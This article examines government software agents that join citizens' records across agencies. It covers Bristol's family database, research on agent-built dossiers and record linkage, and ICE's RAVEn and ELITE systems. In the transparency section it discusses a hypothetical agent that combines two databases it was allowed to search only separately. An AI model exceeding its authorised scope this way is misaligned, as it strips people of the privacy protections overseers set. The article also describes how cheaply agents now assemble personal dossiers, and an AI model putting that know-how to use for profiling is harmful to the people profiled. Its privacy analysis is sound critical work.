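# Government software agents that combine citizens' records: privacy, proportionality and oversight

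## What is a government data-integration agent, and what held such systems back?

Governments hold records on nearly everyone who lives under them, but the records are spread across separate databases. Police, benefits offices, schools, hospitals, tax offices and immigration authorities each run their own systems, built for their own work. Officials have wanted to join these records for about as long as they have had computers. Software can now do much of the joining without a person directing each step, which has reopened an old argument about how much a state should be able to know about one person.

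In the English city of Bristol, a social worker can look up a child on a web page that combines records from several agencies into what Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* describes as "a single view of a person". The page shows the child's doctor and school, the professionals already involved, recent events from police records, and the number of "vulnerabilities" in the child's immediate family. It draws on the Think Family Database, which covers about 55,000 families and records receipt of benefits, school attendance and exclusions, use of drug or alcohol services, and police events such as offences and domestic incidents. The council's main argument for the page is that it saves staff the time of getting the same facts from each agency.

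NIHR ARC West (2020), a regional health research partnership, counted 600 users of the database and around 5,000 searches a month. Bristol24/7, a local news site, reported supporters' claim that the database has helped protect hundreds of vulnerable young people since 2015. Most of the people in the database do not know they are in it, according to The Bristol Cable (2026), a local newspaper.

### What makes a system an agent

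Bristol's system is not an agent, but it contains most of the things that people confuse with one. It has a database that stores records, a web page that displays them, and an alert service that emails a family's caseworker when, say, a child in that family goes missing. It also has a statistical model that uses attendance, attainment and other data to identify children at risk of leaving school with no job or training to go to. A person decided beforehand which sources each of these would use. Bristol City Council publishes the list in *Insight Bristol Indicator Groups*, which sets out each kind of data with the body that supplies it and the legal powers that allow the sharing.

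A data-integration agent is software that takes a goal or a name, chooses which government databases to query, joins the results, and reports or acts on them with little step-by-step human direction. The combined file it produces on one person is called a dossier.

The important word there is "chooses". A database returns what someone asks it for. A fixed matching program compares files that a person has named, by a rule that a person has written: everyone on the benefits roll against everyone on the public payroll, for instance, in the same way every month. A risk-scoring model takes in data about a person and puts out a risk score, a number that ranks people by the estimated chance of fraud, crime or some other outcome. An agent might use all of these on the way to an answer. Suppose an official asks one whether a certain tenant has moved out. It might check the housing file, find a partner's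 name there, look the partner up in school records, get a new address from those, and then try that address in the police database. Nobody wrote that route down in advance. (The border is blurry in practice, since agency comes in degrees, and a search box with a chatty interface is not an agent just because a vendor sells it as one.)

Most new agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. The model only produces text, so programmers turn it into an agent by having ordinary software run some of that text as commands. They give the model a goal and a description of each tool it can use, such as a database search. The model writes a plan and then a command for one of the tools. The software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another command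 or its final answer. This cycle may repeat a few times or a few hundred. Because the model can work with both caseworkers' free-text notes and tables, the agencies do not need to agree on a common format first.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a chain can reveal. A student posts a conference's acceptance email with the name blacked out and mentions that it is a first paper. Another post from the same account praises the food near campus, and the platform shows that it came from a city with only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so a reader can work out the student's name, which neither post contained. Chen and colleagues built an agent that started from little more than a name and an affiliation and produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for under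 $3. All of this information was on the public web. Government databases are harder to get into, but their records are tidier and often include identity numbers, so joining them should if anything be easier.

### Information overload as a safeguard

The idea that such software would matter for privacy long predates language models. In his doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Software agents, surveillance, and the right to privacy*, Schermer (2007) argued that the quantity of data had been protecting people. Storage had become cheap, so agencies kept everything and had more than anyone could search by hand, which he called information overload.

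Schermer gave three reasons why governments had so far done little data surveillance of named individuals. They lacked the tools, their agencies did not cooperate, and the law restricted them. He called the first two de facto safeguards because they protected citizens even though nobody had designed them to. He expected both to disappear. Tools were improving, and agencies were under strong pressure to cooperate after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which American agencies had failed to prevent partly because they did not share what they knew. After that "only the law remains", he wrote, and legislators had drafted it before software agents existed.

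American law has a related idea called practical obscurity. A fact can be open to anyone and still be private in effect because finding it takes so much work. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly direct measurement of how much of that work is left. The researchers built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. It matched professional investigators in answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read the dossiers on themselves rated them highly accurate, and their median guess was that each represented 30 hours of human work. In one case the agent had worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number.

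*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) reports similar costs for a different task, identifying people from supposedly anonymous records of their movements. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, and many attempts can run at once. However, these averages are per attempt rather than per successful identification, and the study did not test the same task without an agent, so it is weaker evidence of a saving than the contest with professional investigators.

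For governments themselves the evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from a single company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Sabin's *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarised the surveillance cases. A religious affairs intelligence office in China had gone from "many teams of analysts" to one office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to create a system that collects data from mobile phone operators and builds dossiers on people. These figures measure the amount of work produced, not its quality.

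Still, Schermer seems to have been right on the main point. The effort needed to gather information about people once protected their privacy, and for anyone with an ordinary trail on the web, that protection is mostly gone. Inside government it is disappearing unevenly. Reading and joining records now takes very little effort, but an agent still needs someone to give it access, and the law and agencies' reluctance to share can limit that access.

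### More surveillance, or a different kind

Schermer distinguished between quantitative and qualitative effects of agents. He thought most would be quantitative, changing the scale of surveillance but not its nature. Officials would gather and monitor data more cheaply, mine it more effectively, and connect separate systems. Each official would get more done, and some tasks would need no official at all. He thought existing law could handle these quantitative effects up to a point.

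The qualitative effects come from the agent's autonomy, and they also worried him, because the law might be unable to deal with them. One is delegated authority. A statute gives investigative powers to an officer, and it is unclear whether unsupervised software holds those powers too. Another is emergent behaviour. Interacting agents can do things that nobody programmed, and it is hard to write a rule against conduct that nobody can predict. He also expected agents to adapt, perhaps beyond the task they were authorised to do.

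Loss of transparency seems the most practical of these worries today. In older data mining, a person chooses the sources in advance, so it is always clear which ones the program links, but with an agent that has a broad mandate it may not be. Schermer's example was an agent that is allowed to search each of two databases but not to combine them, and combines them anyway. A language model can easily do this without malfunctioning, because both sets of results end up in the same working text and the model draws on all of it when it writes the next line. In *Surveillance and Privacy in the Ubiquitous Network Society*, Schermer (2009) added that transparency would also suffer because private companies would own much of the data and the state would tap into it, so people could no longer tell who had access to what.

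Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI tools are making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but are not fundamentally changing whom governments target, which makes the change quantitative. That may be true of the cases he has seen, but Schermer himself admitted that quantitative and qualitative changes are hard to separate. Constantin (2026), in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, drew on a WIRED investigation to describe how police can use a product from Flock, an American maker of licence-plate cameras, to search for people by the way they move around, with no plate, name or crime to start from. Schermer classed searches for patterns as a quantitative change, yet he also wrote that they make everyone a potential suspect, which sounds like a qualitative one. Paleka and colleagues note that some American courts apply the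 "mosaic theory", under which the long-term collection of someone's movements is a search under the Constitution even if any passer-by could have observed each movement, so the quantity of data collected can already make a legal difference.

### The forecast and what happened

Schermer used the timetable in the AgentLink Roadmap, a 2003 plan from a European network of agent researchers. The roadmap forecast closed systems within single organisations from 2005 to 2008, systems crossing organisational borders from 2008 to 2012, and open systems in which agents from different designers meet from 2012 to 2015. After that, it forecast networks with almost unlimited numbers of mobile agents that learn new skills as they work. Schermer said in a footnote that his own estimate was more conservative. He expected the quantitative effects first, and the qualitative ones only once agents were more intelligent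 and information systems could work together.

By 2015 very little of this had arrived in government offices. Bristol began its database that year, with people choosing the sources and reading the display, roughly the stage the roadmap had forecast for organisations in 2005. The roadmap was also wrong about the mechanism, which was to be agents communicating in a shared formal language. The main standards body had produced 96 specifications by the time Schermer wrote, but they never became common infrastructure. Agents became useful in the 2020s through language models, which can handle records that nobody has standardised. Sabin reports that by 2026 Chinese officials were using Claude to query government surveillance databases. The roadmap's dates were therefore out by about a decade, and Schermer's footnote qualifying them has proved more accurate than the dates themselves. His guess about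 the order also looks right so far, since costs have clearly fallen and questions about authority and transparency are only now becoming practical.

### Earlier attempts to join the files

Privacy concerns, as well as technical difficulty, held governments back. In 1965 a committee of American social scientists proposed a National Data Center to combine federal agencies' statistical files for research. Congressional hearings the next year focused on whether a center built for statistics could also produce files on individuals. The proposal's supporters had no convincing answer, and the center never opened.

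In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set out what became known as the fair information practice principles. There should be no secret systems of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record says about them and how it is used, and to correct it if it is wrong. They should also be able to stop an organisation from using information they gave for one purpose for another without their consent. Organisations that keep personal records should make sure the records are reliable and take precautions against misuse. Congress put a code of fair information practices into the Privacy Act of 1974, and many later privacy laws around the world draw on the same ideas.

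Total Information Awareness came closest to what an agent does now. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the project after the September 11 attacks. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) describes a plan in which teams would invent terrorist attacks, work out which transactions each would require, and then look for those patterns in communications, financial, education, travel, medical and veterinary records. Congress ended the funding in 2003 after an intense public controversy, but some of the research moved to a group that worked with the National Security Agency. The dispute returned in 2025, with reports that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency wanted a single central database of federal records.

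Congress could stop the earlier projects because they needed its money. A central store of copied records (the warehouse model) requires staff, machines and funding. An agent can also work where each agency keeps its own database and lets others query it (the federated model), so there may be no large project for a legislature to refuse. In Mali, the work needed only one consultant. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the operations it had found, but Sabin reports that the Malian government ran its platform locally on other models.

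The main restraint left in that situation is purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them, or for a compatible one. This rule partly replaces the barrier that separate filing cabinets once provided, since it reserves school records for school purposes even when the police could open them in a second. It usually fails through function creep, in which data or a whole system approved for one purpose comes to be used for others. Schermer gives the example of MATRIX, a system that several American states commissioned in the same years as Total Information Awareness. It combined public and commercial databases to help police identify terrorists, but by the programme's own figures, only 2.6% of the queries related to terrorism.

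## How does an agent assemble a file on one person?

In the earlier example, an official asks an agent whether a tenant, here called Ann Marsh, has moved out. The official types the name and the question and gets a one-paragraph answer a few minutes later. To produce it, the agent has to get into several databases, work out which of them matter, handle their different formats, decide which records concern this Ann Marsh and not another, pull facts out of caseworkers' notes, resolve contradictions and write up the result.

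Most of this work is older than language models. Somebody can check a fixed matching program's choices before it runs, but an agent makes those choices again for each request, so it can go wrong in ways nobody has tested.

### Getting in

The software around the agent sends each query to a database under some account, and the database releases only what that account may see. An agency can have the agent use the account of the official making the request, so it can retrieve only what that official could look up by hand. Or it can give the agent a separate account, which is simpler to run but needs broad access because the agent serves people with different jobs. Unless something else checks who is asking, a housing clerk can then use the agent to get any record the fraud team can.

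RAVEn, an analysis platform at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), is a well-documented case. In ICE's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment* (2020), an impact assessment (a written analysis, made before a system goes into use, of its risks to people), the agency set out how it would limit access. By default, users see in RAVEn only the data they can already see in the original system. Every record carries one or more tags, and the platform compares these with the user's permissions, whichever tool the user has open. (RAVEn as described in 2020 was not an agent, because ICE staff decided tool by tool which data to connect. The assessment is also a plan, so it is weak evidence of what happened later.)

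Tags like these control who sees which record, but not what the software does with two records that the same user may see. They would therefore not stop Schermer's agent from combining two databases that it is allowed to search but not to combine.

### Choosing where to look

The language model chooses its sources by reading descriptions of the databases it can reach, usually lists of tables and columns with a few notes. An agent can go from one database to another with only these descriptions and permission, without the prepared link that a fixed program needs.

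*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 104 questions that each require at least two databases. The agents made about ten database queries per question on average, and on one question Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged more than 38. In a government system, many of those queries would be about people other than the subject of the file. An agent assembling Ann Marsh's file would search for her partner and children because an earlier record mentions them. If that record is out of date, the later queries concern the wrong household, even if the agent carries them out well.

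Agents seem fairly good at picking sources. Among the wrong answers in this test, Ma and colleagues put only 11% down to choosing the wrong data, against 31% for a flawed plan and 57% for a sound plan badly carried out. (An AI judge did the sorting. A human who checked 30 cases agreed with it fully on 20 of them, so the order is more reliable than the percentages.)

Large organisations often keep several copies of the same data, which makes it harder for an agent to choose the right one. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated companies whose tables, memos and policies change over time. The largest company had about 1,400 tables, and 68% of its tasks had redundant copies alongside the authoritative tables. Agents sometimes used a stale or partial copy. For example, an extract made for last year's housing audit would still show Ann Marsh at her old flat.

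### One store or many

An agent can search a warehouse of copied records, or it can query each agency's database under the federated model and combine the results. Much of the recent American debate is about which of these the federal government is building. The government denies that it is making a "master database".

In July 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, compared the two models in a technical guide, *What Is a Database?*. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the guide found that a federated system can do much of what a central database does, so the two raise similar concerns about privacy, civil liberties and security.

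An official who requests a dossier on one named person, such as Ann Marsh, reads the same paragraph whether the agent searched one store or five. Searching separate databases also copies records out of them, one person at a time. Some of the systems that RAVEn uses have rules against bulk copying, and ICE gives the FBI's National Crime Information Center as an example. Once someone becomes a subject of interest, RAVEn sends that database the person's name, date of birth and sex, and adds the criminal history it receives to its own analysis.

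The models differ more when a search doesn't start from a name. RAVEn copies American and foreign trade records in bulk, and ICE was developing tools to find organisations that export sensitive material in ways unlike others in their area. That kind of search needs everyone's records at once, so a database that can only be searched by name cannot support it directly. This is a real protection, but it is weaker against an agent than against a person, because an agent can work through ten thousand names overnight unless the database limits the number of queries.

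Records copied into a warehouse go out of date, while a live query in a federated arrangement returns the current record. ICE rated the risk of outdated data in RAVEn as only "partially mitigated" by frequent refreshes and by analysts checking the original system. An agency can leave a federated arrangement by closing the connection, but if it leaves a warehouse, someone also has to delete the copies of its records.

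According to MeriTalk, the guide warns that an attacker who breaches one agency could use that agency's access to reach everything the others have put in a warehouse. Federation avoids the single store, but the agency that collected the data still loses some control over how recipients protect it.

### Making the formats fit

Agencies name and code the same things differently. One housing system might show that a tenancy is current by leaving its end date blank, and another might use a status code that only a staff manual explains. Someone has to write the rules for translating between systems if the program is fixed, but a language model can read the column names, a few sample rows and the manual, and then write the queries itself.

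The agent's success depends heavily on the manual. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the lists of tables and columns, it answered 54.6% of 256 questions correctly. Adding one retrieved document raised this to 71.2%. When the model could search all the files and run queries in several steps, it reached 88.8%, or 94% counting right answers in the wrong layout. With the same access, two models that anyone can download and run scored lower, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.7% and the much smaller Gemma 4 at 47.1%. An agency that is not allowed to send its records to an outside company might have to use a downloadable model.

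Results were much lower in the test by Ma and colleagues. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, answered 57% of questions correctly on the first attempt and 70% correctly at least once in five attempts. The models were older than Opus 5.5, but the data were also deliberately messy. A book had the identifier "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another. Contract amounts appeared as figures in some rows and in words in others, and the letter O sometimes replaced a zero. The marking was lenient. A reply passed if it contained the complete right answer, even alongside wrong statements, so a dossier with one true address and one false one could pass.

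Neither group tested agents on police or welfare files, so how well an agent would do in a real housing department depends on which group's data the department's files resemble. Decades-old records typed by many different clerks are probably closer to the messy data.

The worst mistakes at this stage go unnoticed. When Ma and colleagues removed the hints about corrupted identifiers in a set of federal contract data, the agents never detected the corruption, ran fewer queries and returned wrong answers. When two columns don't match, a database usually returns fewer rows instead of an error message, so a missing record looks the same as one that never existed.

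### Deciding whose record it is

Record linkage means deciding whether records in different databases concern the same person. This is mostly easy if both databases hold the same identity number. Without a shared number, the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, but people can share, change or misspell these details. Because shared identifiers make linkage easier, Captain Compliance's *CDT Report Examines Privacy Risks in Expanding U.S. Government Data Sharing* lists them among the design choices that affect how much harm consolidation can do.

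The standard method for matching records comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. It uses two numbers for each field. The number m is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because clerks make typing errors and people marry or move. The number u is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the evidence for a match, and a field that disagrees adds log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. These weights are measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds of a match. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, explains that software can estimate the weights from the records themselves, without anyone labelling examples.

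Suppose the agent searches a register of 10 million people in which Ann Marsh has exactly one record. Before the agent compares any details, the odds that a given record is hers are about 1 in 10 million, or −23.25 bits. The agent finds a record with her surname and date of birth but a different postcode.

| Field | Result | m | u | Weight in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | log2(0.95/0.001) = +9.89 |
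| Date of birth | agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | log2(0.97/0.00004) = +14.57 |
| Postcode | disagrees | 0.8 | 0.0001 | log2(0.2/0.9999) = −2.32 |
| Total | | | | +22.14 |

Adding the total to the starting point gives −1.11 bits, which is odds of about 0.46 to 1, or about a 32% chance that the record is hers.

This figure is low, even though the surname and date of birth both match, because a stranger could share them by coincidence. Among 10 million strangers, about 0.4 on average will share both (10 million × 0.001 × 0.00004). The chance that Ann Marsh's own record agrees on both but has a different postcode is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.2, or about 0.18. So the record is roughly twice as likely to belong to a stranger. If the postcode had also agreed, the odds would have been about 18,000 to 1 in favour of a match.

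These figures depend on the question, which is awkward for a general-purpose agent. The official already suspects that Ann Marsh has moved, and a changed postcode is hardly evidence against a person who has moved. If only three in ten such tenants still had the old postcode on file, m for that field would be 0.3 and the chance of a match would rise to about 62%. The method in this simple form also treats the fields as independent, which they are not within families. A twin sister at the same address would match on surname, birth date and postcode, and would get the same 18,000 to 1. (Agencies can compare scrambled versions of these fields so that neither sees the other's records, but scrambling does not solve either problem.)

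A language-model agent may do none of this arithmetic and simply continue writing from the two records as if they belong to one person or to two. It can use information about names that a comparison of spellings leaves out. Dasanaike notes that a common measure of similarity gives "Robert" and "Roberta" 0.97 out of 1 but "Robert" and "Bob" only 0.50, and any decent language model was trained on enough text to do better. But the agent has no count of the other people in the register who share Ann Marsh's surname and birthday unless it runs a query, and in the example above that number determines the result.

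Dasanaike tested several methods on voters in North Carolina who had changed address, searching for each in a file of one million using only a name and birth year. When every voter was in the file, all the methods scored around 97% on F1, which combines the share of links that are right with the share of true matches found. Dasanaike then removed the true record for a fifth of the voters and counted how many of these the software linked to somebody else. Splink, a free program based on Fellegi and Sunter's method, did so for 8.8% of them. Dasanaike's own EnsembleLink, which uses language models to rank the candidates, did so for 6.5%, and fastLink, another program of the Fellegi-Sunter type, for 1.8%. The lowest rate was 1.0%, for fuzzylink, which uses GPT-5.2 to label sample pairs.

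So a language model can help, but a well-chosen cutoff seems to matter about as much, since two programs built on the same theory differ almost fivefold in how often they match someone who has no record in the file. This rate is especially important in a government search, because an agent will often look for people who are not there. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenants have a police record. At Splink's rates, a search of the police file would find about 47 of the 50 and give about 84 other tenants a stranger's record. At fuzzylink's rate, about 10 other tenants would be given one. Each of these is a false match, a link between records of different people, and can lead an investigator to the wrong person.

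Language models help most with matching names in different scripts. Dasanaike linked the names of people, organisations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English forms. Both Fellegi-Sunter programs scored below 6% on F1, while EnsembleLink scored 76%. Yet when the right name was missing from the list, EnsembleLink linked 34% of names to a wrong one. Immigration records contain many names in different scripts, so agents will probably be most useful there and also most often wrong.

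### Reading the notes, and guessing beyond them

Much of what agencies know is in free text. Before language models could follow instructions, extracting it took preparation. ICE describes how staff marked up investigation reports by hand, showing names, addresses, phone numbers and which person used which phone. They trained a model on these reports, tested it on others they had marked and set aside, and would release it only when it reliably found the same things. A current language model needs only an instruction. This saves months of work, but an agency can now start using the tool without making the set of marked reports that would show how often it is wrong.

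Ma and colleagues found that, instead of reading the text in a column, agents nearly always search it with a regular expression, a pattern for pulling out strings of characters. One agent's pattern for MALE also matched inside FEMALE, so it mislabelled patients' gender. Another agent mistook part of a book's ISBN for its year of publication. No agent solved any of the questions on a set of patents whose dates came in forms like "March the 18th, 2019". Having the model read each note would avoid these errors, but it would cost more and could introduce others, such as shortening "neighbour thinks she has a lodger" to "has a lodger".

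The model can also add facts that no database contains. Experts on AI and privacy convened by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that AI may reveal sensitive information in raw data sets (*OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance*, 2026). A model can sometimes infer race or caste from little more than a name. Dasanaike gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the names and counties of Florida voters from four racial groups, and it picked the right group 83.8% of the time. Given only the names of Indian legislators elected from seats reserved for either Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, it identified the correct group with 99.2% accuracy.

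When Dasanaike asked the same model for Lebanese voters' religious sects, it was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics. It returns a single category in either case, so an official cannot tell a near-certain inference from one that is usually wrong.

### Contradictions, scores and the summary

By now the agent may have Ann Marsh's old address from the housing file, a new one from her son's school record, and the old one again from a police note from March. A fixed program would apply a rule, such as using the latest entry. An agent with no such rule has to weigh dates and sources as it writes, and agents are known to handle dates poorly.

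One task set by Zhang and colleagues asked how many of a company's customers had been in the lowest loyalty tier on August 21. An update on August 26 had overwritten the tiers, but a separate table kept the history. Claude Opus 5.5 read the current tiers in all 12 runs and answered 880 instead of 826. In two of the runs, the history table appeared in its search results, but the model did not query it. It got the other seven columns right every time, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt this one. If an agent made the same error while investigating a person who lost a benefit last week but claimed it lawfully in the spring, it would make the spring claim look suspicious.

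Some systems then calculate a score from the joined data, as ICE's later tool ELITE does when it rates how likely an address is to be current. A risk-scoring model normally treats each field as true, so a record with a 32% chance of being Ann Marsh's counts as fully as her own tenancy agreement unless the system's designers have made it account for the uncertainty.

The written summary can leave out doubt about a match in the same way. "A record with the same surname and birth date but another postcode" easily becomes "her record". StateScoop's *Governments must consider risks to privacy, civil rights before consolidating data* reports the CDT guide's view that AI tools improve record matching but also produce hallucinations (statements with no basis in the data) and wrong matches that are hard to explain. Errors from earlier stages also accumulate in the summary. If each of five steps is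 right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only about 77% of the time.

### Handing the file over

ICE deliberately made the last step in RAVEn slow. It wrote that the platform could not alter its source systems and that at least one other analyst or agent would review each product before it became a lead. Analysts were to check matches against the original databases. Someone then had to type the findings into a new report of investigation, and agents had to investigate further before taking any enforcement action. ICE deletes products that nobody uses, but keeps those connected to a case for 20 years after the case closes.

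The retyping is useful because it puts a person between RAVEn and the case system. But an analysis inside RAVEn stays linked to its source records and changes when they do, and a typed report presumably does not. RAVEn's extraction tool also reads reports of investigation, so if reviewers miss a false match, it can turn up in a later search looking like a second, independent source. An agent that writes directly into the case system could cause the same problem within minutes, without anyone having read the report.

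## Which governments use such systems, and how much do they do without a person?

In 2020 ICE staff still decided tool by tool which data RAVEn should connect. Newer systems make more of these choices themselves. An investigation involves choosing whom to look at, where to search and what to look up next. A system is more autonomous the more of these choices it makes without a person.

| Type of system | What a person chooses | What the software does | Example |
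| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search tool | The subject, the database and the question | Returns matching records | A clerk looks up Ann Marsh in the housing file |
| Automated dossier | The subject | Collects records from sources that someone fixed in advance | Bristol's page on a child |
| Ranked leads | The rule or the filters | Proposes people or places to look at, often with a score | Bristol's model of which children may leave school with no job or training |
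| Agent | The goal | Chooses its own queries and decides from the results what to search next | The hunt for Ann Marsh through housing, school and police files |

The scale measures autonomy, not danger, and one product can fall at several points on it. Nearly all the government systems that outsiders have described in detail do no more than produce ranked leads.

### ELITE

The best-documented recent system is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which the American data company Palantir built for ICE. The main public source on how it works is a leaked user guide, which the technology news site 404 Media reported on in its January 2026 article *‘ELITE’*.

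An officer who opens ELITE sees a map of people whom ICE might want to detain. The officer can filter it under headings such as "Location" and "Criminality", and select people one at a time or draw a shape around an area to see everyone in it. Selecting a person brings up a dossier with a name, a photo, a date of birth, an Alien Number (the code the government gives each immigrant) and an address. ELITE also shows where the address came from and gives it a confidence score out of 100. Officers can start from a name or number instead, and look up as many as 50 people at once. Supervisors approve the selections before officers go out to make arrests.

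ELITE's Special Operations filter narrows its map to groups that ICE's leaders have chosen in advance. Officers may need to turn off ELITE's normal safeguards during these operations, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* published a retyped version of the guide.

ELITE is both an automated dossier and a source of ranked leads. The software combines the records and plots people on a map, and officers choose whom to pursue. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it selects which databases to query on its own.

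The confidence score is easy to misread as the probability that a person lives at the address shown. It depends on the source of the address and how recent the data are, and the guide gives 98.95 and 77.25 as examples. An ICE officer whom court records call JB treated the score as a probability, testifying that officers would not go to a house with one pin if "the likelihood of them actually living there is like 10 percent". That reading is correct only if about 77 of every 100 people with a score near 77 live at the address shown, and ICE has not published any test of this. Even a well-tested score would not show that the person is in the country unlawfully, which the guide tells officers to confirm separately, or that all the records in the dossier concern the same person.

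### The official description

American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the entry from ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), makes ELITE seem much more limited. ELITE became operational on 7 June 2025 and is meant to deal with hard-to-read addresses in warrants and rap sheets (lists of a person's arrests and convictions). Commercial large language models extract the addresses, and ELITE adds them to its leads. According to DHS, the models do nothing else, and ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. Officers then review the leads and decide which to act on.

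This account and 404 Media's reporting may not conflict about the AI, although Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, see a conflict between them. The inventory covers uses of AI, and neither a map nor a score based on an address's source and age needs AI. A programmer could write such a score as a short formula. So it may well be true that the language models only read addresses.

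DHS's entry on ELITE is misleading because the tool does more than tidy addresses. An officer who draws a line around a neighbourhood gets a set of people to consider arresting. DHS writes in the same entry that officers share ELITE's leads across offices to coordinate operations. It also relied on the narrow description to classify the tool as not high-impact.

Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ELITE first appeared on officers' phones in the winter, during the immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. But officers in Oregon seem to have used it in October 2025, so ICE may have introduced it region by region. Five ICE officials told Loftus that it is now standard on every deportation officer's phone.

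### One raid in Oregon

The fullest account of ELITE in use comes from a lawsuit over arrests in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025. JB suggested in testimony that officers had used ELITE to generate leads for the raid. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports the court's findings.

ICE's Portland office sent a team to an apartment complex. In a group chat, one officer called it "target rich", meaning that the owners of several vehicles there had a criminal record or an "immigration nexus". Team members passed number plates at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. They saw a man get into a white van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. The officers pulled a woman from the van, and one of them photographed her with Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition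 app. The app returned a "similar person", and a second search returned a different person.

Officers chose every step of these searches, although an agent could have run most of them in one go, and the results were still unreliable. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai, who granted a preliminary injunction in February 2026, highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". An immigration nexus could mean little more than some past contact with the immigration authorities, even for someone who had since become a citizen. The officers were also in a hurry, and one testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

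### What goes into ELITE

The guide mentions addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, from the agency that handles immigration applications, and from "CLEAR", probably the Thomson Reuters data product of that name. DHS adds its own Enforcement Integrated Database. JB testified that ELITE "pulls from all kinds of sources", and the guide refers to upcoming sources.

Some later additions have little obvious connection with immigration enforcement. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE gave Palantir Medicaid data that ICE was not supposed to have. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) describes an internal report from July 2026, according to which voter data from six states were awaiting entry into ELITE. ICE's Innovation Lab had already "enriched" the data, which usually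 means merging in other records, but the report did not specify which ones. Voter rolls contain very few noncitizens, so it is unclear why ICE wanted the data.

Even court papers do not always make clear which system holds which records. According to filings unsealed in autumn 2026, DHS agents stored information about people who observed ICE's operations in Maine. Political Wire's *ICE Has Been Dumping Protester Photos Into a Database* (2026) quotes a WIRED report that refers only to "a Palantir-built database". Knutson identifies it as ELITE. InternetUA's *ICE могли збирати досьє на протестувальників у базі Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same reporting, identifies it as Investigative Case Management, which Palantir has run for ICE since 2014, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. DHS denies having a database that tracks "domestic terrorists", but *ICE denies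 having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that officials have acknowledged collecting information on some protesters.

### Tips from the public

ICE also uses language models to process tips people submit through its website. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a system, in operation since 2 May 2025, in which the model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list. The summary is in English whatever language the tip came in, and analysts can click a button to translate more of the text.

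This system is hard to place on the scale because it doesn't search for anything. It processes one tip at a time and mainly affects the order in which people read them. Analysts read tips in urgent categories sooner, so a tip the model miscategorizes may wait. They also see the model's summary before the details, which could affect how they interpret an ambiguous accusation.

Palantir supplies both this system and ELITE. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* mentions another new Palantir product at ICE, an assistant that helps with debugging software, querying databases and analysing system metrics. The inventory lists it as a coding aid, not as a tool for investigating people, although writing database queries is the skill an agent most needs.

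### Police in the United States

American police forces can buy software from companies such as Axon, Motorola Solutions and Flock that searches body-camera footage, large datasets and case files. Some of it is part of central platforms that combine sensitive databases and police records, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. More than 300 public safety agencies use software from Mark43, which sells a feature called BriefAI that summarises a case for investigators and supervisors. The company told Stateline that dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating its AI features. Arkansas is developing a central platform to connect data across the state's police agencies and support AI analysis.

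BriefAI produces something close to an automated dossier, though on a case instead of a person. In a more open-ended use, police in Cape May County, New Jersey, used AI to look for clues that detectives might have missed in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy (News From The States, *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations and proof*, 2026). Software that looks for overlooked connections in an old file is closer to an agent than software that summarizes one, but a person still has to give it the file.

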